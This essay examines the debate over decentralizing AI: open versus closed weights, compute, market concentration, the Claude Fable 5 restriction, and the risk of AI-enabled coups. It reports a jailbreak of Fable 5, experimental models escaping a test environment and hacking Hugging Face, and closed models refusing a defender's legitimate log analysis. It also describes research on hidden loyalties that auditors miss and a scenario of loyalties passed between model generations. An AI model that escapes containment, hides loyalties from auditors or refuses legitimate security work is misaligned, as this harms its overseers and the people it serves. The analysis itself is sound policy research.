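# Decentralizing AI: a check on corporate power or a source of proliferation risk

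## What would be spread, and why it is disputed

Decentralizing AI means spreading control over artificial intelligence among many people and institutions, instead of leaving it with the few companies that build the most capable systems. Supporters see this as a check on corporate power. They mostly propose that developers publish their models for anyone to download and run, and that more people get access to the computing power models need. Opponents fear that wide release would give dangerous abilities to people nobody can supervise, or put systems into use that nobody can correct. Much of the disagreement arises because some parts of an AI system cost almost nothing to copy, while others are scarce and expensive.

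### Weights, training and compute

The model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called weights. To answer a question, a computer converts the user's text into numbers, runs them through a fixed series of calculations with the weights, and produces the reply a word or part of a word at a time. Developers set the weights through training. They start with random values, have the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and use an algorithm to adjust each weight slightly to improve the prediction. After many adjustments, the predictions become good. Developers usually follow this with a shorter round of training that teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning, at a small fraction of the original cost.

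Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it. The weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy, but using it requires hardware that can run the model. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion weights, fills 405 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight. An Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI, has 80 gigabytes. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running the model takes at least eight H100s, which cost about $200,000, not including the servers. Some much smaller models run on a personal computer.

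Compute means the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. Training takes far more compute than running, and a model of Llama's size needs thousands of chips for weeks or months of training. According to *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), outsiders can detect chips, count them and deny them to a buyer, and few companies make them. A government that wants a say in who builds AI can therefore control compute more easily than weights, which are files.

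### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A closed model is one that people can use only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host, such as Claude Fable 5 from the American company Anthropic. The weights stay on servers that the developer or host controls. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer can monitor how people use the model, cap the number of requests, investigate abuse, cut off accounts, update the safeguards, or discontinue the model. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. They include refusals trained into the weights, and filters and human reviewers in the service around the model.

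Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but usually not its training data or full training code. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of the largest current open-weight models, with 2.8 trillion weights, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. The download includes only the safeguards trained into the weights, which the user can try to train away. The developer's filters and reviewers do not cover downloaded copies.

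Open-source AI must meet a stricter standard. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make those freedoms practical, it also requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require all the data itself. The Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a stricter rule would shut open source out of fields such as medicine, where the law often forbids sharing the records used to train a model. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, OLMo, from the American non-profit Ai2, passed. Llama 2, from Meta, and Mixtral, from the French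 company Mistral, failed because they lacked required components or had incompatible legal terms.

People tend to mix up the last two categories in everyday speech. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that people who talk about open models typically mean models with open weights, whatever else the developer has published. Most politicians and executives who argue over "open source AI" mean the same thing. The difference matters most to anyone who wants to check how a developer made a model, or to make another.

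### Four things that can be spread

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four different goals that AI companies mean by that phrase: wider use, wider development, wider sharing of profits, and wider participation in governance. For the debate over open models, "development" is too broad, because modifying an existing model and training a new one take very different resources. Profit-sharing is as much a matter of tax law as of release policy, so this section sets it aside. That leaves four things that "decentralizing AI" might spread: use, the power to modify models, the power to train them, and the power to decide how AI is governed.

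The ability to use AI is the easiest to spread, and closed models spread it well. Hundreds of millions of people can use a chatbot without gaining any control over it. Modifying a model requires either its weights or the developer's permission to fine-tune it through the developer's service, plus some skill and compute.

The power to train models is much harder to spread, and publishing weights does not spread it. A company that releases weights but keeps its data secret and its data centre private has, in the words of *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), "redistributed an artifact without redistributing the capacity to produce or contest it". People who want to spread training itself therefore propose public compute and decentralized training. Public compute means chips and data centres that public bodies pay for or own and allocate for public purposes. In decentralized training,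 many small participants train a model jointly over a network. *BlockTrain*, one such proposal, would break training into pieces small enough for consumer machines.

Decentralizing AI would also spread the power to decide what a model may do, who may have it, and how much risk is acceptable. The firm that makes a closed model holds most of this power, though a government can override it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for any foreign national to use Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching the model off for all users worldwide, as the pro-open essay *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* recounts. The restriction was temporary, but while it lasted, users in the US and abroad had no say in it.

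Spreading decisions about AI can conflict with spreading everything else. Seger and colleagues point out that if a public, properly consulted, preferred to restrict some kind of model, democratic governance would mean less open development. Their example is an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would benefit from using it directly, and someone could use it to design toxins. A society might sensibly limit the tool to a few users and make sure that the medicines reach everybody. Seger and colleagues therefore prefer the term "broad accessibility" when that is all people mean, and would keep "democratisation" for cases where the people affected get to choose.

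The four can be separated. Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise patients' notes. It downloads an open-weight model and rents chips by the hour from a cloud company instead of buying several hundred thousand dollars' worth. Solaiman and colleagues count this as self-hosting, as distinct from local hosting, where the hospital would own the machines, and managed hosting, where another organisation would run the model for it.

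The hospital can now use the model on its own terms. It pays the developer nothing, sends it no records, and can keep the same version for as long as it likes, though its notes still pass through the cloud company's machines. The hospital can also modify the model, for instance by fine-tuning it on its doctors' abbreviations, if someone on staff knows how.

An organization that receives only a model's weights is no better able to train such a model than before. It does not know what data went into the model and could not afford the compute to repeat the training. An open-source model would help with the data problem, but not with the cost of compute. The Open Source Initiative gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that uses the published description of a dataset to build one with the same structure from its own patients' records.

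Control is divided among several parties. The hospital chooses what its copy does and when to replace it. The developer chooses whether to release a better version, and under what licence. The cloud company sets the rental price and can end the contract, although the hospital could then move its copy to a competitor. The patients have no say unless the law or the hospital gives them one.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

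People who worry about release often conflate several dangers. Misuse is harm that a person directs a model to do, as when a criminal has it write code for breaking into a hospital's network. Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. A scheduling assistant meant to shorten a waiting list might do so by striking patients off it, though nobody asked for that. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, perhaps because it evades them or because copies are running in more places than anyone can find. It goes further than a developer losing control of a published model. Moonshot cannot switch off the copy of Kimi K3 that a hospital runs on rented chips, but the hospital can do so in a few seconds. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, and so can misuse if somebody deliberately lets a system run out of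 control.

### The dispute in its shortest form

In August 2026 David Sacks, an investor who had been President Trump's "AI czar", summarized the dispute on the social network X. He wrote that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) is "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks and his allies believe it is "too powerful to centralize" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

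The first half of the slogan is Sacks's description of his opponent, Amodei, who does not accept it. A few days earlier, in a reply to the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei had called a very similar contrast "a false choice". He agrees that AI tends to concentrate power, and attributes this to the advantage that more compute gives. He says open weights help somewhat but shift power towards whoever has the most chips. He thinks well-designed rules can restrain the leading companies, deal with the dangers and still leave room for open-weight models. In a statement that Anthropic published in July, he denied ever having sought a ban on such models, called the harmless ones "a public good", and asked for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

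The slogan's two claims could both be true, because "distribute" refers to weights and "centralize" refers mostly to who decides. Someone could consistently hold that a particular model is too dangerous to publish and that its developer should not be the one to make that decision. Sacks and Amodei also disagree about whether any institution is fit to make it instead. Sacks expects a regulator to create queues and handicap American firms against Chinese ones.

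The two sides disagree about frontier models, current and future, rather than about every model. *MAIAM* argues against releasing the most capable systems but would leave weaker ones open to keep the benefits of openness. CSET observes that some people who are happy to open today's models would oppose opening more dangerous future ones.

### The two arguments

The case for spreading AI starts from concentration of power, meaning that a few firms, officials or individuals control AI and what it lets its owners do. If a handful of companies own the models that everyone else's work comes to depend on, they can set prices, refuse customers and decide what the technology will and will not do. Publishing the weights gives people an alternative. It lowers the cost of entry for competitors and, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), widens the set of actors with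 real influence over how AI develops and who oversees it. Some supporters add that weights are not worth much without chips, and call for public compute as well. Many also suspect the motives behind calls for restriction, since closed-model companies would gain from it. They warn of regulatory capture, in which rules that ostensibly protect the public in practice protect the incumbents. The argument holds only if control of models really confers this kind of power, publishing weights takes a useful amount of it away, and ordinary remedies such as competition law would not do the job with less risk.

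Opponents of decentralization distinguish diffusion from proliferation. Diffusion is the spread of AI models and their use, harmful or not, and hardly anyone objects to the spread itself. Proliferation is the spread of dangerous capabilities to people whom no developer or state can supervise. Opponents argue that some frontier models can, or soon will, seriously help someone plan a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and that a developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. They add that a misaligned model could not be recalled either, and that each additional developer is another that might carelessly build one.

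This argument depends on premises that need defending. One concerns marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools and models. If an attacker could have done nearly as well with a search engine and last year's model, the release adds little risk. Another concerns the offence–defence balance, or whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders once both have it. Amodei suspects that it does in biology, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending a population against it takes years.

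The last dispute is about the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. If the lag is short, a company that keeps its weights closed delays the danger only briefly, unless it can persuade or compel everyone else near the frontier to do the same.

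## Corporate power over AI: its forms and its extent

People who want to decentralize AI say that a few companies have too much power over it. They can mean three different things by "power", and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Market power is a company's ability to charge more, or offer worse terms, than it could if its customers had good alternatives. It often comes from lock-in, the cost of leaving a supplier. A bank that has built its customer service around one company's model would have to rewrite the instructions it gives the model and retest everything before switching, so the supplier can raise its price by almost as much as switching would cost.

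Gatekeeping power is the ability to decide who may use a model and for what. A developer uses it when it closes an account, reserves a model for selected customers, or trains a model to refuse questions about explosives. Nearly everyone wants developers to do some of this. A refusal does little harm to a customer who can get an equally good model elsewhere, so gatekeeping power usually grows with market power. But even in a competitive market, a customer has no alternative if every developer trains its models to refuse the same legitimate request.

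Political domination is the power to override voters, courts and elected governments, at the extreme by seizing the state. Ordinary lobbying falls far short of it. A company that sold most of a country's accounting software could overcharge every business there and still be unable to stop parliament from regulating it. Political domination does not require market power either, since a government laboratory that had never sold anything could in principle build the AI system that somebody uses to seize the state.

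### Market power, layer by layer

The AI industry has roughly four layers. Some companies make chips, others put the chips in data centres and rent them out (the cloud), others train models, and others build applications with those models.

Nvidia is by far the largest seller of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced ones for Nvidia and most of its rivals. Nvidia's market value passed $5 trillion in October 2025, the highest of any company. That is only indirect evidence of market power, since investors were also betting on growing demand, but they would hardly have paid as much if they had expected competitors to take Nvidia's profits soon.

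Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out well over half of the world's cloud computing capacity by value. They also operate in the other layers. Google designs its own AI chips, trains the Gemini models and sells applications that use them. Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic and rent compute to it, which complicates counting Anthropic and Google as independent competitors in the market for models.

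The most quoted figure for the model layer is that three providers account for about 88% of American companies' AI use. Hrant Kostanyan repeats it in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) and argues that such concentration lets a few firms set prices, dictate terms and control the pace of change for everyone who builds on their models. Kostanyan is AI governance lead at Reflection, which develops open-weight models and would gain if his argument persuaded readers.

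The 88% comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern et al., 2025), a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Between 7 and 25 November 2025, Menlo and a research firm surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at US companies. Respondents estimated what share of their AI workloads ran on each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each company's applications and checked them against published accounts where it could. The resulting percentages are estimated shares of spending through APIs, the interfaces that let one company's software send requests to another company's model. Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, as its report discloses.

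The survey left out companies outside the United States and people who type questions into a chatbot. Menlo estimated that US companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, and the 88% is a share of only the $12.5 billion that went to model APIs.

Estimates vary with the sample. *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Menlo survey, put the same three companies' combined share at 77%. Langfuse's *State of LLMs September 2025* (2025) used data from the company's own tool, which developers use to record and debug their applications' calls to models. In that data, OpenAI led by a wide margin and Anthropic had only 7%.

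| Share of model use | End of 2023, Tully and colleagues | Mid-2025, Tully and colleagues | November 2025, Tully and colleagues | September 2025, Langfuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 25% | 27% | 55% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 32% | 40% | 7% |
| Google | 7% | 20% | 21% | 13% |
| The three together | 69% | 77% | 88% | 75% |

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The November 2025 shares give 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770, before counting the small providers, and the Langfuse shares give about 3,250. The two samples put different companies on top, but the model layer looks highly concentrated in both. An antitrust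 court would still ask whether "API spending by large US companies" is a market, or whether those companies could easily switch to something the surveys do not count, such as running an open-weight model themselves.

On Menlo's figures, the index was about as high at the end of 2023 as two years later, yet over that period OpenAI lost nearly half its share and Anthropic more than tripled its own. Lock-in cannot have been very strong if so much business moved so fast, but most customers switch among the same three companies. A newcomer would struggle to join them. According to Tully and colleagues, model developers have announced close to $1 trillion of commitments to build AI infrastructure, and nearly half of all venture funding has gone to a handful of frontier laboratories.

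Prices are also mixed evidence. Menlo says the cost of running models has been falling, which one would not expect if suppliers had much market power. It also says that people who use AI for programming and similar frontier work are "quite price-insensitive" and will pay more for performance. If so, the company with the best coding model could raise its price without losing many of these customers, and Menlo puts Anthropic's share of the coding market at 54%. Suppliers may for now have little market power over ordinary uses of AI but a good deal over the most demanding ones.

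Applications are much less concentrated. Menlo estimates that start-ups took 63% of revenue from AI applications in 2025, up from 36% a year earlier, and counts at least 50 AI products with annual revenue above $100 million. In programming, the start-up Cursor took customers from Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, which had arrived first. One reason was that Cursor let programmers use each new model as soon as it came out, while Copilot's users had to wait for Microsoft's choice of partners. Competition among applications therefore relies on open access to models, and application companies still depend on model developers, who also sell their own applications, such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude Code. Menlo has invested in many of the start-ups it writes about, so its enthusiasm for them deserves the same caution as its figures for Anthropic.

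All of these shares are from 2025, and the market has grown greatly since. In August 2026 Kahn relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, up from $47 billion in May and more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025. The $65 billion covers customers worldwide, so it is not directly comparable with Menlo's figures for US companies, but it is about five times what Menlo estimated US companies spent on model APIs in all of 2025. Using the 88% to describe late 2026 assumes that the shares stayed the same as the market grew.

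Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in a reply to Gavin Baker that AI's need for compute tends to concentrate economic power, but wrote that this was very different from only one or a few companies existing in future. Baker had said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense", while Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not directly denied saying it. Baker's account is secondhand, and neither side has produced a recording.

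Amodei's concession and his denial are compatible, because an economy can hold millions of companies while a few suppliers take an unusually large share of the profits, as electricity and railway companies once did. If the cost of compute is the source of concentration, rules that exempt small developers, which Amodei says Anthropic favours, may keep regulation from worsening it but will not make chips cheaper. Sacks suspects that such rules would in practice suit only Anthropic. Amodei replies that many of the rules his company has supported exempt firms below a threshold of revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most capable models.

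### Gatekeeping power and the Fable 5 restriction

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, especially against use for hacking. Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a limited set of customers. Three days later, the company received a government letter directing it to suspend access to both for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Sharma reports in *Why US has restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos* that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials cited national security in the letter but did not specify their concern.

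Anthropic switched both models off for everybody instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality, and left its older models running. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm analysis in the National Law Review, calls this the first known case in which the US government used export controls on a particular frontier model. It also warns companies that a foreign employee can trigger a breach without opening the chatbot, if an internal tool passes that employee's requests to the model.

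The government apparently acted because it had found a "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards, as Chow (2026) reported the next day in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*. Most public information about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play it down. The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It said it had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government applied that standard to everyone, no frontier developer could release anything new.

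The government decided to cut off foreigners, and Anthropic complied while objecting in public. In that sense the episode counts against the idea that AI companies have escaped state control. But the government could act so quickly only because Anthropic held the weights. One letter to one company took the model away from, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people. Had Anthropic published the weights on the Tuesday, a directive on the Friday would have stopped further official downloads but left every existing copy working. When a few companies keep frontier models closed, they also give a government an easy way to cut off access, so people who fear corporate gatekeeping and people who fear state gatekeeping have reason to worry about the same arrangement.

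Anthropic had some discretion too, since a company that could verify its users' nationality might have kept Americans connected. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this process did not fit that description.

The immediate damage was limited because customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8 or switch to a competitor. The British government still took the episode as a warning. Officials began assessing how losing access to frontier models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would affect British consumers and businesses, according to a *Financial Times* report that relied on unnamed sources and that Kahn summarizes. One fear was that even a short delay in access could lower productivity and leave British companies more exposed to attackers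 using AI. Britain has meanwhile promised money for domestic AI hardware and companies. For Britain, it makes little practical difference whether Anthropic or the US government turns the model off, because British voters cannot remove either from power.

A case from July 2026 shows gatekeeping by companies more clearly. Experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face's staff asked leading closed models to analyse the logs, but the models refused because their safeguards classed the request as hacking. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China.

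Kostanyan concludes from this that restrictions hinder defenders while attackers get around them. One incident is weak evidence for so general a claim, since the same refusals may have stopped many attackers who never made the news. The incident does show that a general rule, applied automatically, can shut out a legitimate user in an emergency without anyone at the company deciding to do so. Developers could reduce the problem by giving verified security teams a less restricted model, much as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but they would still decide who counts as a defender.

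### How AI could help someone seize a state

Economic concentration is far too low to explain fears of political domination. Hadshar (2025) observes in *Extreme power concentration* that power is still widely spread, with more than two billion people living in electoral democracies and no company earning as much as 1% of world GDP. At $65 billion a year, Anthropic would earn roughly a twentieth of 1%. The argument that a few people might use AI to take over concerns what AI could do in future and does not depend on market share.

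Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, set it out in detail. They have two kinds of seizure chiefly in mind, which Davidson explains in an interview on a podcast, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). In a military coup, part of the armed forces overthrows the government. In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office removes the checks on it, for example by ignoring the courts. Their argument runs roughly like this:

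1. Nobody can seize or hold a state alone. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and they can refuse.
2. AI systems will surpass the best human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and will be able to replace many of the people on whom rulers depend.
3. One person or a small group could control such systems, which would not refuse as people do.
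4. That person or group could therefore take over a state, perhaps even an established democracy, without the cooperation that coups have always needed.

The most obvious way to gain the control described in step 3 is for a head of state to order that military robots put his commands above the law. The authors expect armed forces to be cautious about this, but think competition with rival powers could push them to deploy such weapons too early. Plotters would not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest from intervening.

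Control could also be secret. The head of an AI company who had replaced most of his researchers with AI systems that obey only him could tell those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, until models that had it were running weapons for an army whose tests had not detected it. No human staff would be involved, so nobody could blow the whistle.

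Finally, a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves. If AI became better than people at AI research, the leading project could pull far ahead of its rivals, and its managers could claim that security required them to restrict access. They could then use the systems to design weapons, hack into military robots built by others, or look for weak points in a constitution.

The new rulers would be harder to remove than past ones. A general strike would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs, and the rulers could eventually replace their own supporters as well.

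There is some evidence for the secret kind of control. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) reports that researchers can already train hidden loyalties into open-weight models that auditors miss if they see only the models' answers. It also cites a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Both fall far short of a coup. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* distinguishes how widely a loyalty operates from how far its designer has fixed the model's behavior in advance. A model that inserts a specific flaw into code when it meets a specific phrase would be narrow in both respects. A coup would presumably require a model that served its master in many situations and worked out for itself how to do so.

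Step 2 is a forecast, and the rest of the argument depends on it. The systems would have to run an army, or enough of one, reliably and against opposition, and skill at programming or hacking would not be enough for that.

The list of likely plotters includes heads of state and military officials as well as the heads of frontier AI projects, so the argument does not apply only to companies. In the scenario used to illustrate the danger, the US government combines frontier development and compute in a single project, and the man it puts in charge uses the project to overthrow the president. Moving AI from companies to the state would not remove the danger, and the scenario suggests it could make it worse. Publishing weights is also only a partial solution, because a developer can publish one model while keeping a better one for itself.

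### Objections to the coup argument

In an interview for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Zershaaneh Qureshi put two doubts to Hadshar, one of which was that existing checks and balances would prevent such a plot. The reply from step 1 is that those checks depend largely on people who can refuse, so they weaken as AI replaces those people. That is true, but a government's defenders would have AI too. If a defence ministry, several companies and allied states all had systems about as good as the plotter's, the plotter would face something like the opposition that coups face now. The authors say the risk is greatest when one project is far ahead of its competitors or when armies deploy fully autonomous weapons. The risk therefore depends most on the size of the gap between the leader and everyone else, which also bears on the separate question of how many developers there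 should be.

Qureshi also worried that the argument relies on extreme assumptions about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems. Part of it does, since a project could hardly get so far ahead of its rivals without some speed-up of that sort. But an army of obedient robots would still be dangerous if AI improved steadily and everybody had it, as long as the robots' chain of command ended in one person. Hadshar also thinks slower changes could be just as dangerous, such as rising inequality and a public less and less able to tell what is going on.

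A commenter on *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* doubts that loyalty is the right concept for systems that lack the continuity of a human life. This seems to be mostly an objection to the word, since a system can serve its owner by keeping other people out, as a lock does, without being loyal in the human sense.

Some readers of *AI-Enabled Coups* accept that such coups are a danger, but object that a human takeover would be less bad than a takeover by AI systems, and might prevent one. One reader assumed that an AI takeover would destroy all of the future's value and a human takeover a tenth of it. If the chance of an AI takeover is 30%, the expected loss is 30%, while a human takeover that ended the race to build AI, and with it the danger of an AI takeover, would lose only 10%. On these assumptions, a coup is the better outcome whenever the chance of an AI takeover is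 above 10%.

The authors reply that the commenter assumes a successful coup is equally likely whether or not AI systems are under control. A plotter has to trust AI systems with enormous power and cannot have many people watch over them, because most people would oppose the plot. If the systems still hand power to the plotter, they were probably obedient all along, and the chance of an AI takeover was small. The coup would then have lost a tenth of the future and prevented very little. The authors concede that some measures against coups could raise the risk of an AI takeover, so each one needs to be checked for this. The commenter's assumption of one tenth is also open to dispute, and Davidson has argued that one person ruling the whole world might be worse than rule by AI.

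The objection most immediately relevant to policy is that leaders could exploit the fear of a coup. A president who claimed to be guarding against one could install allies to supervise the AI companies, or speed up the race with China to keep the wrong people from getting there first. When a reader raised this worry in the comments on *AI-Enabled Coups*, the reply was that any one person's chance of ending up on top is tiny, so leaders would do better to join others in preventing anyone from succeeding. Another comment agreed, but pointed out that leaders do not always reason this way, since the Cold War powers repeatedly backed dictators whose allegiance was doubtful. *AI-Enabled Coups* itself admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, which include audits for hidden loyalties and rules on who may use the most capable systems. Hadshar's article for 80,000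 Hours is similarly cautious, advising most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, because badly executed plans could backfire.

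## Open weights as a check on monopoly

Few supporters of open weights claim that publishing them would stop a coup. Most have ordinary commercial power in mind, and their argument runs in four steps:

1. Publishing a model's weights lets other people build on it without training a model themselves.
2. Some of those people become real rivals to the leading firms.
3. The rivalry limits what the leading firms can do.
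4. The leading firms therefore lose power, and not only some of their profits.

The evidence is good for the beginning of this argument and gets thinner towards the end.

### Building on a model someone else trained

In November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees want fewer companies to use these models, which gave them a motive to make the practice look widespread. But their case studies rest on documents, briefings and written answers from three companies: Airbnb, the food-delivery firm DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

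Airbnb uses its own versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, for customer support. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that one assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. The models run on US-based providers' servers, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Airbnb told House committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility", according to Uren (2026) in Lawfare.

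Anysphere used an open-weight model to compete with the leading laboratories directly. In March 2026 it introduced Composer 2, a programming model that it described as frontier-class. Within a day an outside developer had found an identifier for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, in Cursor's traffic. A co-founder, Aman Sanger, then admitted that the company should have disclosed the connection, according to 一色 (Isshiki), in *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも*, a Japanese article from August 2026. Composer 2.5 followed in May on the same base, which Anysphere disclosed this time. It cost $0.50 per million tokens of input and $2.50 per million of output, a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.7. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

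Anysphere still had to pay for a great deal of training. Isshiki writes that 85% of the compute used for Composer 2.5 reportedly went to the company's own additional training. Kimi's release saved it the initial stage of training and the data collection for that stage, but a company without access to many chips could not have done the same. Airbnb's kind of adaptation is much cheaper and presumably much more common. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face made by modifying Qwen. Most of them probably have few users, but their makers did not need Alibaba's permission.

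### How much people use open-weight models

Open models can be useful without competing much with closed ones. Nagle and Yue (2025) tried to measure this competition in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. They combined scores on standard tests of ability with price and usage data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers a single interface to many models and passes each request to the model the developer picks.

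Closed models processed 80% of the tokens on average and cost about six times as much as open ones, so they received more than 95% of the revenue. Yet they scored only about 10% better, and open models typically caught up with any given closed model within three to six months.

The shares have since changed a great deal. The investor Tunguz found in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open-weight models processed more than two-thirds of OpenRouter's tokens. According to Uren, they received 60% of the tokens sent from the United States in August 2026, and most of those models were Chinese. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six of the nine busiest models in the week to 22 November were Chinese, and that these six processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens. A year earlier the whole platform had processed about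 7 trillion a week.

| Source | Period | What the share counts | Share of OpenRouter tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | Average, in a draft of November 2025 | Open models | 20% |
| Tunguz | A snapshot from June 2026 or earlier | Open-weight models, leaving out traffic not classed as open or closed | 69% |
| Uren | August 2026 | Open-weight models, requests from the US only | 60% |
| Yicai Global | Week to 22 November 2026 | The six Chinese models among the busiest nine | 53% |

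The rows show that open models are no longer a neglected fifth of OpenRouter's traffic. Each row measures something different, so together they are not evidence of a rise followed by a decline.

OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market, with just under 1% of spending on running language models by Nagle and Yue's estimate. Its data omit requests sent directly to a developer's own service or a cloud company, everything people type into chatbots, and models that companies run on their own machines. The data therefore miss a good deal of open-weight use on companies' own machines, and the House committees warn that router data could "drastically understate" how common Chinese models are. But they probably miss much more closed-model use through the other channels. In Menlo's data, the three largest closed-model developers received 88% of US companies' API spending, which left only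 12% for everyone else, including the Chinese developers.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Developers sign up to a router because they want to switch between models easily, so they are likely to be the first to leave an expensive supplier. A hospital that has spent a year getting one company's model through its compliance checks cannot switch as easily. *The Undercut*, a July 2026 newsletter by aicentral, presents OpenRouter's shares as shares of American companies' AI traffic, but the figures cannot support that.

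Token share is also a poor measure of revenue share. If open models had 60% of tokens and closed ones still cost six times as much, closed models would take 80% of the revenue. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, describes a market in which closed models get the high-value work and open models get the high-volume, lower-value work. Yicai Global reports that Chinese developers struggle to turn their lead in traffic into income.

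Downloads from Hugging Face give a different view because they include models that people go on to run privately. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analysed 851,000 models, which account for 97.6% of all downloads from the site. The combined share of Google, Meta and OpenAI has fallen steeply since 2022, while Chinese developers and people with no company affiliation have gained. The Manhattan Institute, using Hugging Face's figures, reports that Chinese models had 41% of downloads between February 2025 and February 2026, and American models 36.5%. Download counts are a poor measure of revenue or use, since a single download may serve one student or a million customers.

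Open-weight models hold large enough shares of some kinds of work to be real rivals, mostly in low-cost work and among customers who can switch easily. But incumbents can buy the challengers that open weights help to create, and only merger law can stop them. SpaceX, the frontier developer that makes the Grok models, agreed in June to buy Anysphere and completed the $60 billion purchase in August, five months after Anysphere released Composer 2.

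### What rivalry does to the leading firms

Open weights push prices down by letting companies compete to host the same model. If ten companies run identical weights, a customer has little reason to pay one of them much more than another, so the price falls towards the cost of the chips, electricity and staff. The developer of a closed model can prevent this by choosing who hosts it.

The differences in price are large. Isshiki compared list prices for a million input tokens plus a million output tokens in August 2026. Kimi K3 cost $18, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol $35, and Claude Fable 5 $60. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, cost $5.80 against $30 for Claude Opus 4.8, and the two had almost the same score in Arena AI's ranking of coding ability. These comparisons somewhat overstate the advantage of the cheap models, because models need different numbers of tokens to do the same job and their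 ranks depend on the test. Kimi K3 came first on Arena's list but fourth on another well-known index.

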